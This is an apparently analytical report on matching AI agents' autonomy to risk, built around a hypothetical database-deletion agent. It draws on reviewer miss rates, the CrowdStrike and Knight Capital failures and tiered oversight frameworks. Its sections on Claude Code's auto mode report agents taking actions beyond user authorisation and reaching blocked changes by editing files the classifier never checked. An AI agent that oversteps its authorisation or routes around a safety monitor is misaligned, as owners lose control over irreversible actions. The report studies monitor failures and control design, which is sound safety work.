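where E stands for the average over all situations. The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewer.

Suppose the agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of errors on average. Without covariance, 10% × 20% = 2% of outputs would be wrong and get through. Now suppose one database in five has no named owner. The agent is wrong about half of those and always right about the rest. The reviewer misses 60% of errors about databases without a named owner and 10% of errors about the others. Averaged over all databases, the rates are still 10% and 20%, but all the agent's errors now occur where the reviewer is weakest. The share that gets through is 1/5 × 50% × 60% = 6%, so the covariance adds four percentage points.

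Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio compares the actual escape rate with the one that independence would predict:

ρ = P(escape) / (P(error) × P(miss))

Here it is 6% / 2% = 3. P(miss) has to come from errors planted independently of the agent, so ρ is also the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by its miss rate on planted ones. A reviewer who stops 80% of planted errors therefore stops only 40% of the agent's own when ρ is 3:

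actual catch rate = 1 − ρ × (1 − catch rate on planted errors)

On customer databases, the expected loss after review would then be $600 per deletion instead of $200.

Ghanem summarises findings of correlated errors in several related settings. Knight and Leveson had people independently write 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with 48 programs written by coding agents using 23 models. Many of these programs also failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

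Nogueira and colleagues compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems and also found that the programs failed on the same problems far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Taking a majority vote of five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. More capable models could therefore make fewer errors but become worse at catching each other's errors.

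None of these experiments measured ρ for an agent and its reviewer on real operations, and the two on generated programs had not passed peer review when Ghanem wrote. They are a reason to be cautious about multiplying two error rates, but they do not give an owner a value of ρ to use. Choosing a reviewer from another company only partly solves the problem, because companies train on overlapping public data. In one comparison Ghanem cites, nine models from several companies made broadly the same kinds of coding errors.

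Conventional programs can provide more independent checks. A script that compares each proposed deletion with the list of paying customers does not repeat a language model's mistakes about which databases are idle. But it will miss a database that someone left off the list, and it cannot check whether the owner chose the right rule. Ghanem therefore has people decide what the system should do, take responsibility for the outcome, and keep the power to stop the system.

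A human reviewer is not automatically independent either. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic reviewer called auto mode judged the same 1,053 commands as the human testers and blocked 937, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both reviewers would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. That ratio of about 1.1 indicates a slight correlation, but the improvement was small mostly because the testers caught so few commands overall.

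### Published error rates for automatic approval

Auto mode is the best-documented automatic reviewer for a coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without review. For most other actions, such as shell commands, a classifier based on a Claude model decides whether the user has authorised the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that these cannot lead it to a bad decision. It performed worse when Anthropic included the explanations and the tools' output.

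Its measured miss rate varies widely with the test.

| Test | Wrong or dangerous actions | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in the testers' study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous maintenance requests | 142 | 81% |

The first three results are Anthropic's own. The 17% figure is the most relevant to honest mistakes, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

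*Measuring the Permission Gate*, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), is the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode. They wrote 128 requests to tidy up code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files. Each request had a clear purpose but could leave the exact targets or the risk unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 142 of the agents' 253 actions exceeded the user's authorisation, and that auto mode allowed 115 of those 142. It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions.

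Ji and colleagues chose cases close to the boundary of what the user had allowed, so their 81% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, and neither figure predicts the rate in another company's work. Their rate was high partly because many actions bypassed the classifier. When the expected command was missing, agents often made the same change by editing files, which auto mode allowed without review. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did check. It was worst at stopping actions on a single wrong target, which look less alarming than bulk operations. Deleting one customer database that looks idle would be such an action.

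Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial scenarios, and improvements cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. The classifier now also checks whether a destination is public before the agent sends code there. Nobody has published a repeat of the test with ambiguous requests, so it is unclear whether these changes help with them.

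A reviewer also loses the benefit b each time it blocks a correct action. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A quick filter missed 6.6% of the 52 real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders everything the filter blocks, which cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%. Suppose these rates held for the deletion agent, and that each correct deletion blocked lost $5.

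| Cost of errors per deletion | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | $0.49 | $0.19 |
| Customer database | $66 | $170 |

Using both stages is better for test copies, where unnecessary blocks are the larger cost, but the filter alone is better for customer databases. With either setting, the expected cost for customer databases remains far above the $5 benefit.

Block rates, like interruption rates, do not by themselves show how many harmful actions a tool allows. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve an interruption. These figures describe only how much the tool disturbs its users.

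Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the comparison is less reliable than an experiment because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given its findings about manual approval, that advice makes sense only if people review those changes much more carefully than they usually review approval prompts.

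### What makes a review count

Ghanem sets conditions under which a review can add real protection, and for each he gives a sign that shows whether the owner has met it. He would not count a person who cannot meet these conditions as oversight. The table applies the main conditions to the engineer who reviews deletions.

| Condition | For the deletion agent | How the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
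| Competence | The engineer can tell without the agent's help whether a database is in use | Regular tests without the agent |
| Time | The queue leaves enough time for each decision | Typical review time and length of the queue |
| Information | The engineer sees recent use, dependent programs, the owner's name and the agent's doubts | Decision records with missing entries |
| Judgement first | The engineer records a decision before seeing the agent's | How often the two disagree |
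| Vigilance | Some proposed deletions are deliberate errors | Share of planted errors caught over time |
| Halt | The engineer can stop the agent before the harm becomes serious | Time taken in practice drills |

To keep the engineer competent, the owner has to schedule time for them to practice without the agent. The reviewer also has to be independent of the team that runs the agent, since a colleague with a savings target has a reason to approve.

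An engineer who records a judgement before seeing the agent's is less likely to adopt the agent's view. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own before seeing it. The engineer's list must also include databases that the agent would keep, because a list of only proposed deletions would reveal the agent's answer. Ghanem expects the order to affect how far a reviewer's errors overlap with a model's, but nobody has yet measured this with ρ.

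Planted errors keep the engineer looking for mistakes and let the owner measure c directly. The engineer should not be able to recognise them, and the software has to cancel any planted deletion that the engineer approves. If the engineer catches all of 60 planted errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the catch rate is above about 95%. A $4 review of customer databases requires a catch rate of 99.9%. Demonstrating that would take about 3,000 planted errors without a miss, or 300 working days at ten a day. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent has made. If they are easier to spot, the measured catch rate will be too high, as in the example where the catch rate was 80% for planted errors but 40% for the agent's own.

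A halt also needs testing in advance, as backups do. If the agent makes 200 deletions in an eight-hour day, a halt that takes 12 minutes allows about five more deletions. Ghanem argues that the ability to stop a system should not depend on the models it is meant to stop, since an attacker who has compromised those models may have disabled every check that relies on them. For the deletion agent, the engineer should be able to revoke its credentials directly with the cloud provider, which would work even if the agent failed to follow an instruction to stop.

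## How scale and speed change the class

At 10,000 deletions a day instead of 200, the agent makes 250 deletions instead of five in the 12 minutes it takes to halt it. Ordinary errors multiply with the number of actions, and a fault that affects every action does more damage. A fast system can also do most of its damage before anyone reacts.

### More actions

Suppose the agent deletes 10,000 test copies a day, still with a 0.5% failure probability and a $200 loss per failure. On an average day, it makes 50 wrong deletions, which cost $10,000, while the correct ones earn almost $50,000. The rule b > p × L gives the same answer as before because benefits and losses grow in proportion.

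Volume matters more for rare, large losses. A limit of one ruinous loss per million deletions allows one every 5,000 days at 200 deletions a day, but one every 100 days at 10,000. The owner should therefore set the tolerated probability, ε, for a year of operation and recalculate the limit per deletion whenever the volume grows. Reviewing every deletion also becomes impractical, because 10,000 two-minute reviews a day would occupy 42 engineers full time.

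### Independent errors and shared faults

So far the errors have been independent: one wrong deletion does not make another more likely. Now suppose a single fault makes all 10,000 deletions wrong on 0.5% of days, and the agent makes no mistakes on the rest. For example, the cloud provider might change its usage report so that the agent reads busy resources as idle. Multiple failures with one shared cause are called a common-cause failure.

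| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss on an ordinary day | About $10,000 | $0 |
| Loss on a bad day | About $13,000 | $2 million |
| Chance of losing over $150,000 in a day | Practically zero | 0.5% |
| Severity of a bad day on the military scale | Negligible | Critical |

The expected cost is the same, but a company with $150,000 in the bank could absorb the independent errors indefinitely, while the shared fault would probably bankrupt it within a year, because the chance of at least one bad day in 365 is 84%. The shared fault passes the rule b > p × L but fails the second condition, which limits the probability of an unacceptable loss, so it needs a stricter class unless the owner can absorb a $2 million loss.

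The $2 million may also be too low. If rebuilding a test copy takes an engineer two hours, 13 engineers can repair 50 wrong deletions in a day. The same team would need about 200 days to repair 10,000, while other teams waited for their data.

Shared faults are also harder to find by testing. If a fault occurs on 0.5% of days, there is still a 61% chance that the agent will run for 100 days, making a million correct deletions, without the fault appearing. Each day is a single trial for this kind of fault, so by the rule of three the owner would need 600 clean days to show that bad days are rarer than 0.5%.

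### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

In July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers at once. CrowdStrike's security program contains AI models, but the fault was in conventional software that reads configuration files.

The program, called the Falcon sensor, runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. The company released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released the configuration files that specify which behaviour the sensor looks for without these stages.

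CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. A new sensor version defined a type of configuration with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The early files accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it and nothing went wrong. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its list in memory and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

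Several checks had missed the mismatch:

- All the configurations in the 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March did not trigger the fault.
- The program that validates new files assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- Four earlier releases, in March and April, worked normally because they did not use the 21st field.

CrowdStrike relied on the stress test, the validator and the earlier releases when it sent out the July file. None of these had involved testing a file that used the 21st field, so they were less independent as evidence than they looked.

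CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those affected ran critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off the air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking.

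CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download the corrected file. Some recovered after a restart on a wired connection, which reaches the internet sooner. On the others, as GeekWire reported, someone had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff had to make these repairs on each computer unless they could automate them. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

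CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks and now releases configuration files in stages. Each file goes first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, and the company collects data after each stage before continuing. Customers can also choose where and when they receive these files.

CrowdStrike had treated configuration as less risky than code, although a bad configuration file could crash the same machines. The severity of a change depends on what it can break, whether it is made in code or configuration. The same applies to the deletion agent's instructions and its list of protected databases, because an edit to either affects every later deletion.

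### Knight Capital in 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of unintended trading. This was not an AI failure either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had not used since 2003. That function relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

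In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace the old function and reused the setting that had once switched that function on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

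Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high.

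Staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, so those servers began running the old function too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

Knight had people involved and a limit in place, but neither could work as fast as the router. An engineer watching a fast agent needs a limit that stops it automatically, and should investigate only after it has stopped.

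### Limiting the damage before detection

The amount of damage a shared fault can do before anyone notices it depends on two quantities:

exposure = systems reached per hour × hours to detection

A failure's duration includes the time it takes to stop the automation after detection. The CrowdStrike file reached about 8.5 million devices in 1.3 hours, an average of 6.5 million per hour. If the company had first sent it to 1% of those devices and withdrawn it just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed.

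For the deletion agent, each deletion counts as one system reached. At 10,000 deletions in an eight-hour day, it makes 1,250 an hour. Suppose a faulty update makes every deletion wrong and an engineer notices after four hours.

| Control | Deletions at risk per hour | Hours until the agent stops | Wrong deletions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 4 | 5,000 | $1 million |
| Rate limit of 100 an hour | 100 | 4 | 400 | $80,000 |
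| Automatic stop after six minutes | 1,250 | 0.1 | 125 | $25,000 |
| Update on 1% of the work | 12.5 | 4 | 50 | $10,000 |

The formula also gives the time available to react. A company with $150,000 can afford at most 750 wrong deletions, so without a rate limit or a staged rollout it has to stop the agent within 36 minutes.

A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of systems first and widens it only if nothing breaks. It causes little disruption here because the old version still does the other 99% of the work. But it protects only against faults the new release introduces. If the cloud provider changes its usage report, both versions of the agent may misread it at the same time.

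A rate limit caps the number of actions per hour whatever the cause of the fault, but a strict one is expensive. At 100 deletions an hour, the owner gives up 9,200 deletions a day, worth $46,000, to reduce an expected loss of $10,000 a day. A limit of 1,500 an hour would cost almost nothing and would stop a sudden surge like Knight's, but it would not stop an agent that deletes the wrong resources at its normal pace.

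An automatic stop halts the agent when a measurement crosses a set limit. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For the deletion agent, a useful measurement would be how often other programs try to open resources that the agent has just deleted. A separate program should count these attempts and revoke the agent's credentials if there are more than a few per hour. False alarms are tolerable because a one-hour pause only delays about $6,250 of savings.

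These controls can also work against each other. A small first stage limits the damage but produces few signals for an automatic stop to detect. If a fault affects one system in 1,000, a stage of 100 systems has less than a 10% chance of including an affected system. It takes about 3,000 systems to reach a 95% chance. A release that goes from 1% of systems straight to all of them can therefore miss a fault that a wider second stage would have revealed.

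Faults that appear late can pass every stage. If a database's only user opens it once a quarter, its loss can go unnoticed for up to three months. Even at 100 deletions an hour, the agent would make 52,000 deletions in the 65 working days of those three months. Google Cloud deleted UniSuper's systems a year after the mistaken setting was made, which is longer than any company is likely to wait between stages.

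A rollout stage also does not test functions that nobody uses during it. The sensor version with CrowdStrike's mismatch went through a staged rollout in February, when no file used the 21st field. Knight, too, installed its new code over several days, but the trading programme that needed it did not start until 1 August. Testing each change under the conditions in which it will later run can find some of these faults, and soft deletion is a better defence against the others.

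### When many organisations use the same model

An owner can stage its own updates, but it cannot stop a flaw in a popular model from reaching other companies at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to make 200 deletions a day each, and a flaw makes one day's deletions wrong. Each company loses $40,000, which a company with $150,000 can survive. Together they lose $40 million, and they all ask the same cloud providers for help on the same day.

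No company's own calculation includes that total. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the same problem in banks, where a group of agents could together pose an unacceptable risk even though each looks acceptable alone. Insurers are directly exposed to the total because they may cover many of the affected companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models.

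Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with first formalizing the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

Hiring is the standard example of how scale can make a tool's failures more severe. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model and the same job description, 75% would get none, because every employer would choose the same people. When each employer picked a model at random from a varied set, about 20% still got none.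 Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% does not measure error, but using different models did not make the employers' decisions independent.

Kim and colleagues also measured shared mistakes directly, using multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

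*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, among AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Adding providers therefore did not address the main cause of the correlation. Whether this holds outside finance is an open question.

How much agreement between models counts as excessive depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Random guessing is a weak baseline because anyone would find some wrong answers more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Correlations this high are not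 necessarily alarming. Two forecasters who always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors, since they would make the same error on every question.

Experiments with generated programs avoid part of this problem because each output is either right or wrong. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to treat the circle that passes through three points as the smallest circle around them, when a smaller one sometimes exists.

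Changing the coding tool helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. A majority vote of three programs dealt well with isolated faults. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. However, groups whose members shared the common mistake gained almost nothing from voting. These results come from one specification, so the percentages may not carry over to other work.

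*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible with independent failures overall, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using several models is therefore worthwhile even though their failures overlap.

Shared weaknesses also help attackers. Ghanem points out that an input designed to cause errors in one model often causes them in others with a similar structure, and that someone who plants false examples in public training data can affect every model trained on them. Companies that have never dealt with each other could then suffer the same attack on the same day.

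### How scale can help

Scale also speeds up learning about independent errors. At 10,000 deletions a day, the 120,000 clean trials needed for customer databases take 12 days instead of 600, if the trials run on realistic copies. A provider that collects failure reports from 1,000 companies can notice a rare mistake long before any one company has seen it twice.

A shared system also spreads corrections. After CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file, computers that came online were safe without any action by their owners. If 1,000 companies had each written their own security program, a flaw in one would have affected fewer machines, but each company would have had to find and fix its own flaws.

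Choosing an unusual model just to be different can make matters worse. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the program that failed most often made mostly mistakes that the others did not share. Monoculture can also benefit the people it affects. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that applicants may gain on average when employers use the same algorithm, because those with several offers can choose the job they prefer. However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* reports that the same researchers found that monoculture makes outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals.

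A central fix works only if it can reach the affected systems. CrowdStrike distributed its corrected file the same way as the faulty one, and many of the affected machines could not stay online long enough to receive it. For the same reason, the deletion agent's halt mechanism and backups should not depend on its update system.

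## Rules that combine the factors

To decide which deletions the agent may make unattended, an owner has to combine severity, reliability, reversibility, human review and scale into one rule. Several published frameworks offer such a rule, usually by sorting actions into tiers, with the same degree of oversight for every action in a tier.

### Three ways to sort actions

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, uses two factors: stakes, meaning the harm if the action is a mistake, and reversibility.

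| Tier | Which actions | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low stakes and reversible | Logs and periodic audits |
| Notify | Medium stakes | The user gets an immediate notice and can revoke the action |
| Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person approves the action beforehand |
| Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | The agent cannot act, or several people must authorise it |

In software work, for example, reading code is automatic, proposing a change needs a notice, and merging it into the main version needs approval. The tier also depends on the setting. Sending an email may be automatic in a sealed test environment but need approval when the email goes out from an executive's account. Bahidika therefore expects each company to do its own sorting rather than rely only on the developer's defaults.

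Ghanem caps an agent's autonomy at one of five levels. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the machine only advises. At L2 it acts after a person approves each action, at L3 it acts within an action envelope, and at L4 people hear about the action afterwards or not at all. The cap depends on five criteria:

- consequence
- reversibility
- time-criticality: whether the decision must come faster than a competent person could review it
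- verifiability: whether an independent check exists for what could go wrong
- adversarial exposure: whether an attacker can shape the inputs, or the action changes the AI models or their safeguards

| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4 | Easy to undo, low consequence, independently checkable and little exposed to attackers |
| L3 | All but one of the L4 conditions, or too urgent for review and either easy to undo or checkable |
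| L2 | Serious or hard to undo, with enough time for review |
| L1 | Hard to check, and either serious or exposed to attackers |
| People only | Changing requirements, envelopes or models, disabling a control, accepting remaining risk, signing off an incident |

Some of these rows overlap. Suppose a customer database has a tested backup, a script can check whether anyone uses the database, and attackers cannot influence the agent. Deleting the database meets every L4 condition except low consequence, so it qualifies for L3, but it also fits the description of L2. Ghanem does not state which row takes precedence, so an owner who adopts the rule has to decide in advance.

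Hsu and colleagues grade the actions of banks' agents into twelve classes, by reversibility and consequence.

| Class | Actions | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Read; analyse | Nothing to reverse |
| A3, A4 | Draft for a person; recommend | Full |
| A5 | Write internal notes, propose a code change | Reversible |
| A6 | Merge code, close a case | Partial |
| A7 | Contact a customer, publish | Hard |
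| A8 | Make a limited transaction, such as blocking a card | Partial |
| A9 | Move funds | None |
| A10 | File a report with a regulator | None, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change permissions, deploy to live systems | None, and adds further risk |
| A12 | Create other agents or give them credentials | Extends what the agent can do |

The bank and its regulators choose the controls, and a class does not determine who has to approve an action. The bank lists which classes an agent may and may not use, and states how autonomously the agent works, in what domain and under which controls. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge or deploy them.

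The labels in these frameworks are easy to confuse. Bahidika calls the forbid tier T4, while Hsu and colleagues use T4 for agents that act without real-time approval.

### Frameworks that answer a different question

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) also uses stakes and reversibility, and adds a third factor, affordances, meaning what an agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has more affordances than one with a fixed workflow. The three factors determine how strong the automatic monitoring should be. Two agents that delete the same disk could therefore need different monitoring, even if both need the same approval.

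*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. The levels describe how an agent works with people but do not assign particular actions to a role.

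They also propose a test to find an agent's level. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help until it reaches a required success rate. The test measures how much help the agent needs but doesn't account for the harm its failures cause. If the required rate were 99%, the deletion agent would count as fully autonomous on both test copies and customer databases, because it is right 99.5% of the time on each.

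### Three actions under three rules

Suppose the agent plans to email a customer about a database due for deletion, merge a change to the login code, and delete a live storage volume (a rented disk) that has no backup.

| Action | Bahidika | Ghanem | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | Notify or approve | L1 to L3 | A7 |
| Merge login code | Approve | L2 | A6 |
| Delete the volume | Forbid, or several people authorise it | L2, or L1 if nothing independent can check that it is unused | Not listed; A11 is closest |

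The email has the widest range because its content matters more than the fact that nobody can unsend it. Bahidika puts templated replies and non-critical emails in the notify tier, and other external messages sent on a user's behalf in the approve tier. Under Ghanem's rule, a standard notice that a program can check could reach L3. A free-form reply to a stranger could drop to L1, because the stranger may be trying to manipulate the agent and no program can check whether the reply is right.

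Bahidika's wording of the forbid tier is also too broad. The tier covers anything "catastrophic or irreversible", and Bahidika describes sending an email as intrinsically irreversible, so the rule taken literally would ban every email. The paper's examples of forbidden irreversible actions are large ones, such as transfers above a high threshold. An owner who adopts this rule should therefore ban irreversible actions only when the stakes are also high.

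The rules differ on how much reverting a merge can undo. Hsu and colleagues rank merging code below emailing a customer, presumably because a team can revert a merge. But if the change let strangers log in for a day, reverting it does not recover what they copied. Ghanem gives authentication code as an example for L2, while ordinary code can reach L3 with good tests. Bahidika applies the same default to every merge to the main version.

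Bahidika would forbid deleting the volume or require several people to agree, whereas Ghanem would accept one informed approval. If the volume holds a customer database, the earlier calculation supports Bahidika's stricter rule, because a reviewer who stops 80% of wrong deletions still leaves an expected loss of $200 against a $5 benefit. A tested backup would lower the tier to "approve" under Bahidika's rule and could permit L3 under Ghanem's. The class would stay the same under the third framework, and the bank would record the backup as one of its controls.

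*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud software, makes the setting part of the rule. It denies agents all deletions on live systems and requires approval for deletions in development and staging, where teams build and test changes. Denying deletions suits customer databases, but requiring approval is too strict for test copies, where even a $1 review costs more than the $0.80 expected loss it prevents.

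### What past incidents can show

Bahidika applied the tiers to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. An April 2026 copy held 1,449 incidents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had coded 214 of them in its current scheme, and 177 of those had usable codes for both harm and autonomy. Bahidika assigned 121 of these to the automatic tier, 9 to notify, 6 to approve and 41 (23%) to forbid. Twenty-six of the incidents in the forbid tier involved medium or high autonomy, and Bahidika considers these the cases the tier would most plausibly have prevented or made less harmful.

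The study did not test the rule it was meant to support. Bahidika's rule uses stakes and reversibility, which an owner can judge before an action, but the study used the harm that occurred and the system's autonomy. It placed every event with tangible harm in the forbid tier by definition, so the 23% is only the share of incidents in which such harm occurred. The paper also contradicts itself by placing the 15 events it codes as low autonomy in the forbid tier in one analysis and the notify tier in another.

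Bahidika also treated autonomy level 1 as low and level 3 as high, which appears to reverse the codes. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, level 1 means fully autonomous and level 3 means that a person chooses whether to follow the system's suggestion. Correcting this leaves the figure of 26 unchanged only because levels 1 and 3 each contain 15 of the 41 events.

Once the reversed codes are corrected, the data also contradict Bahidika's conclusion that high autonomy substantially raises the proportion of severe outcomes. Tangible harm occurred in 15 of 98 incidents with fully autonomous systems (15%) and in 15 of 52 where a person made the final choice (29%). People may be more likely to be involved in decisions with serious consequences, so this difference does not show that human involvement makes AI more dangerous.

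Bahidika measured the agreement between CSET's annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would produce 52%, kappa is 0.28 / 0.48, or 0.58. For the tiers, kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 between pairs of annotators, which is moderate to substantial agreement, though one pair shared only eight incidents. The annotators coded harm and autonomy, and Bahidika calculated the tiers from those codes, so the result does not show whether two engineers would put the same proposed action in the same tier.

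CSET developed and applied its taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, so many of the incidents predate today's agents. Bahidika also inferred prevention rather than observing it, and the estimate assumes perfect enforcement. A database of incidents cannot show how much harmless work the same bans would have stopped. Bahidika acknowledges the limitations concerning enforcement and false alarms and calls the study exploratory.

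### Scores and vetoes

Some owners may prefer to average the factors. For example, an owner could rate each of Ghanem's five criteria from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most worrying, and require approval if the average exceeds 5.5.

| Criterion | Delete a customer database, no backup | Answer a stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 10 | 3 |
| Difficulty of undoing | 10 | 8 |
| Difficulty of checking | 2 | 6 |
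| Exposure to attackers | 1 | 8 |
| Time pressure | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The email goes to a reviewer while the deletion goes ahead, because the deletion's three low ratings offset the permanent loss of a customer's records. Doubling the weight of the first two criteria changes the averages to 6.4 and 5.9, which corrects this case. But a criterion can block an action every time only if it can push the score over the threshold on its own, which makes it a veto.

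Hsu and colleagues keep their measurements separate and set the overall assurance level to the lowest level reached on any of four aspects of the agent: autonomy, domain, actions and controls. If independent assessors have verified three of these (level 3) but the bank has only asserted that its controls exist (level 1), the result is level 1. An average would be 2.5 and would hide the untested controls. Similarly, failing any one condition rules out Ghanem's L4, but his L3 allows any one condition to fail.

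A rule with too many vetoes sends almost every change to a reviewer, as Waghmare and Sufi's gate did. A large permanent loss is a better ground for a veto than irreversibility alone, which is too broad, as the email about a delivery date showed. For actions that pass the vetoes, the owner can compare costs in dollars, which can offset each other, unlike ratings from 0 to 10.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

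A rule applied to one action at a time can fail even if every classification is right. Suppose the agent may delete old backups, because the database still exists and an engineer can make a new copy. It may also delete idle databases that have a backup. If it deletes a backup, and then deletes the database because the previous night's inventory still lists that backup, both deletions were permitted but the data is permanently lost.

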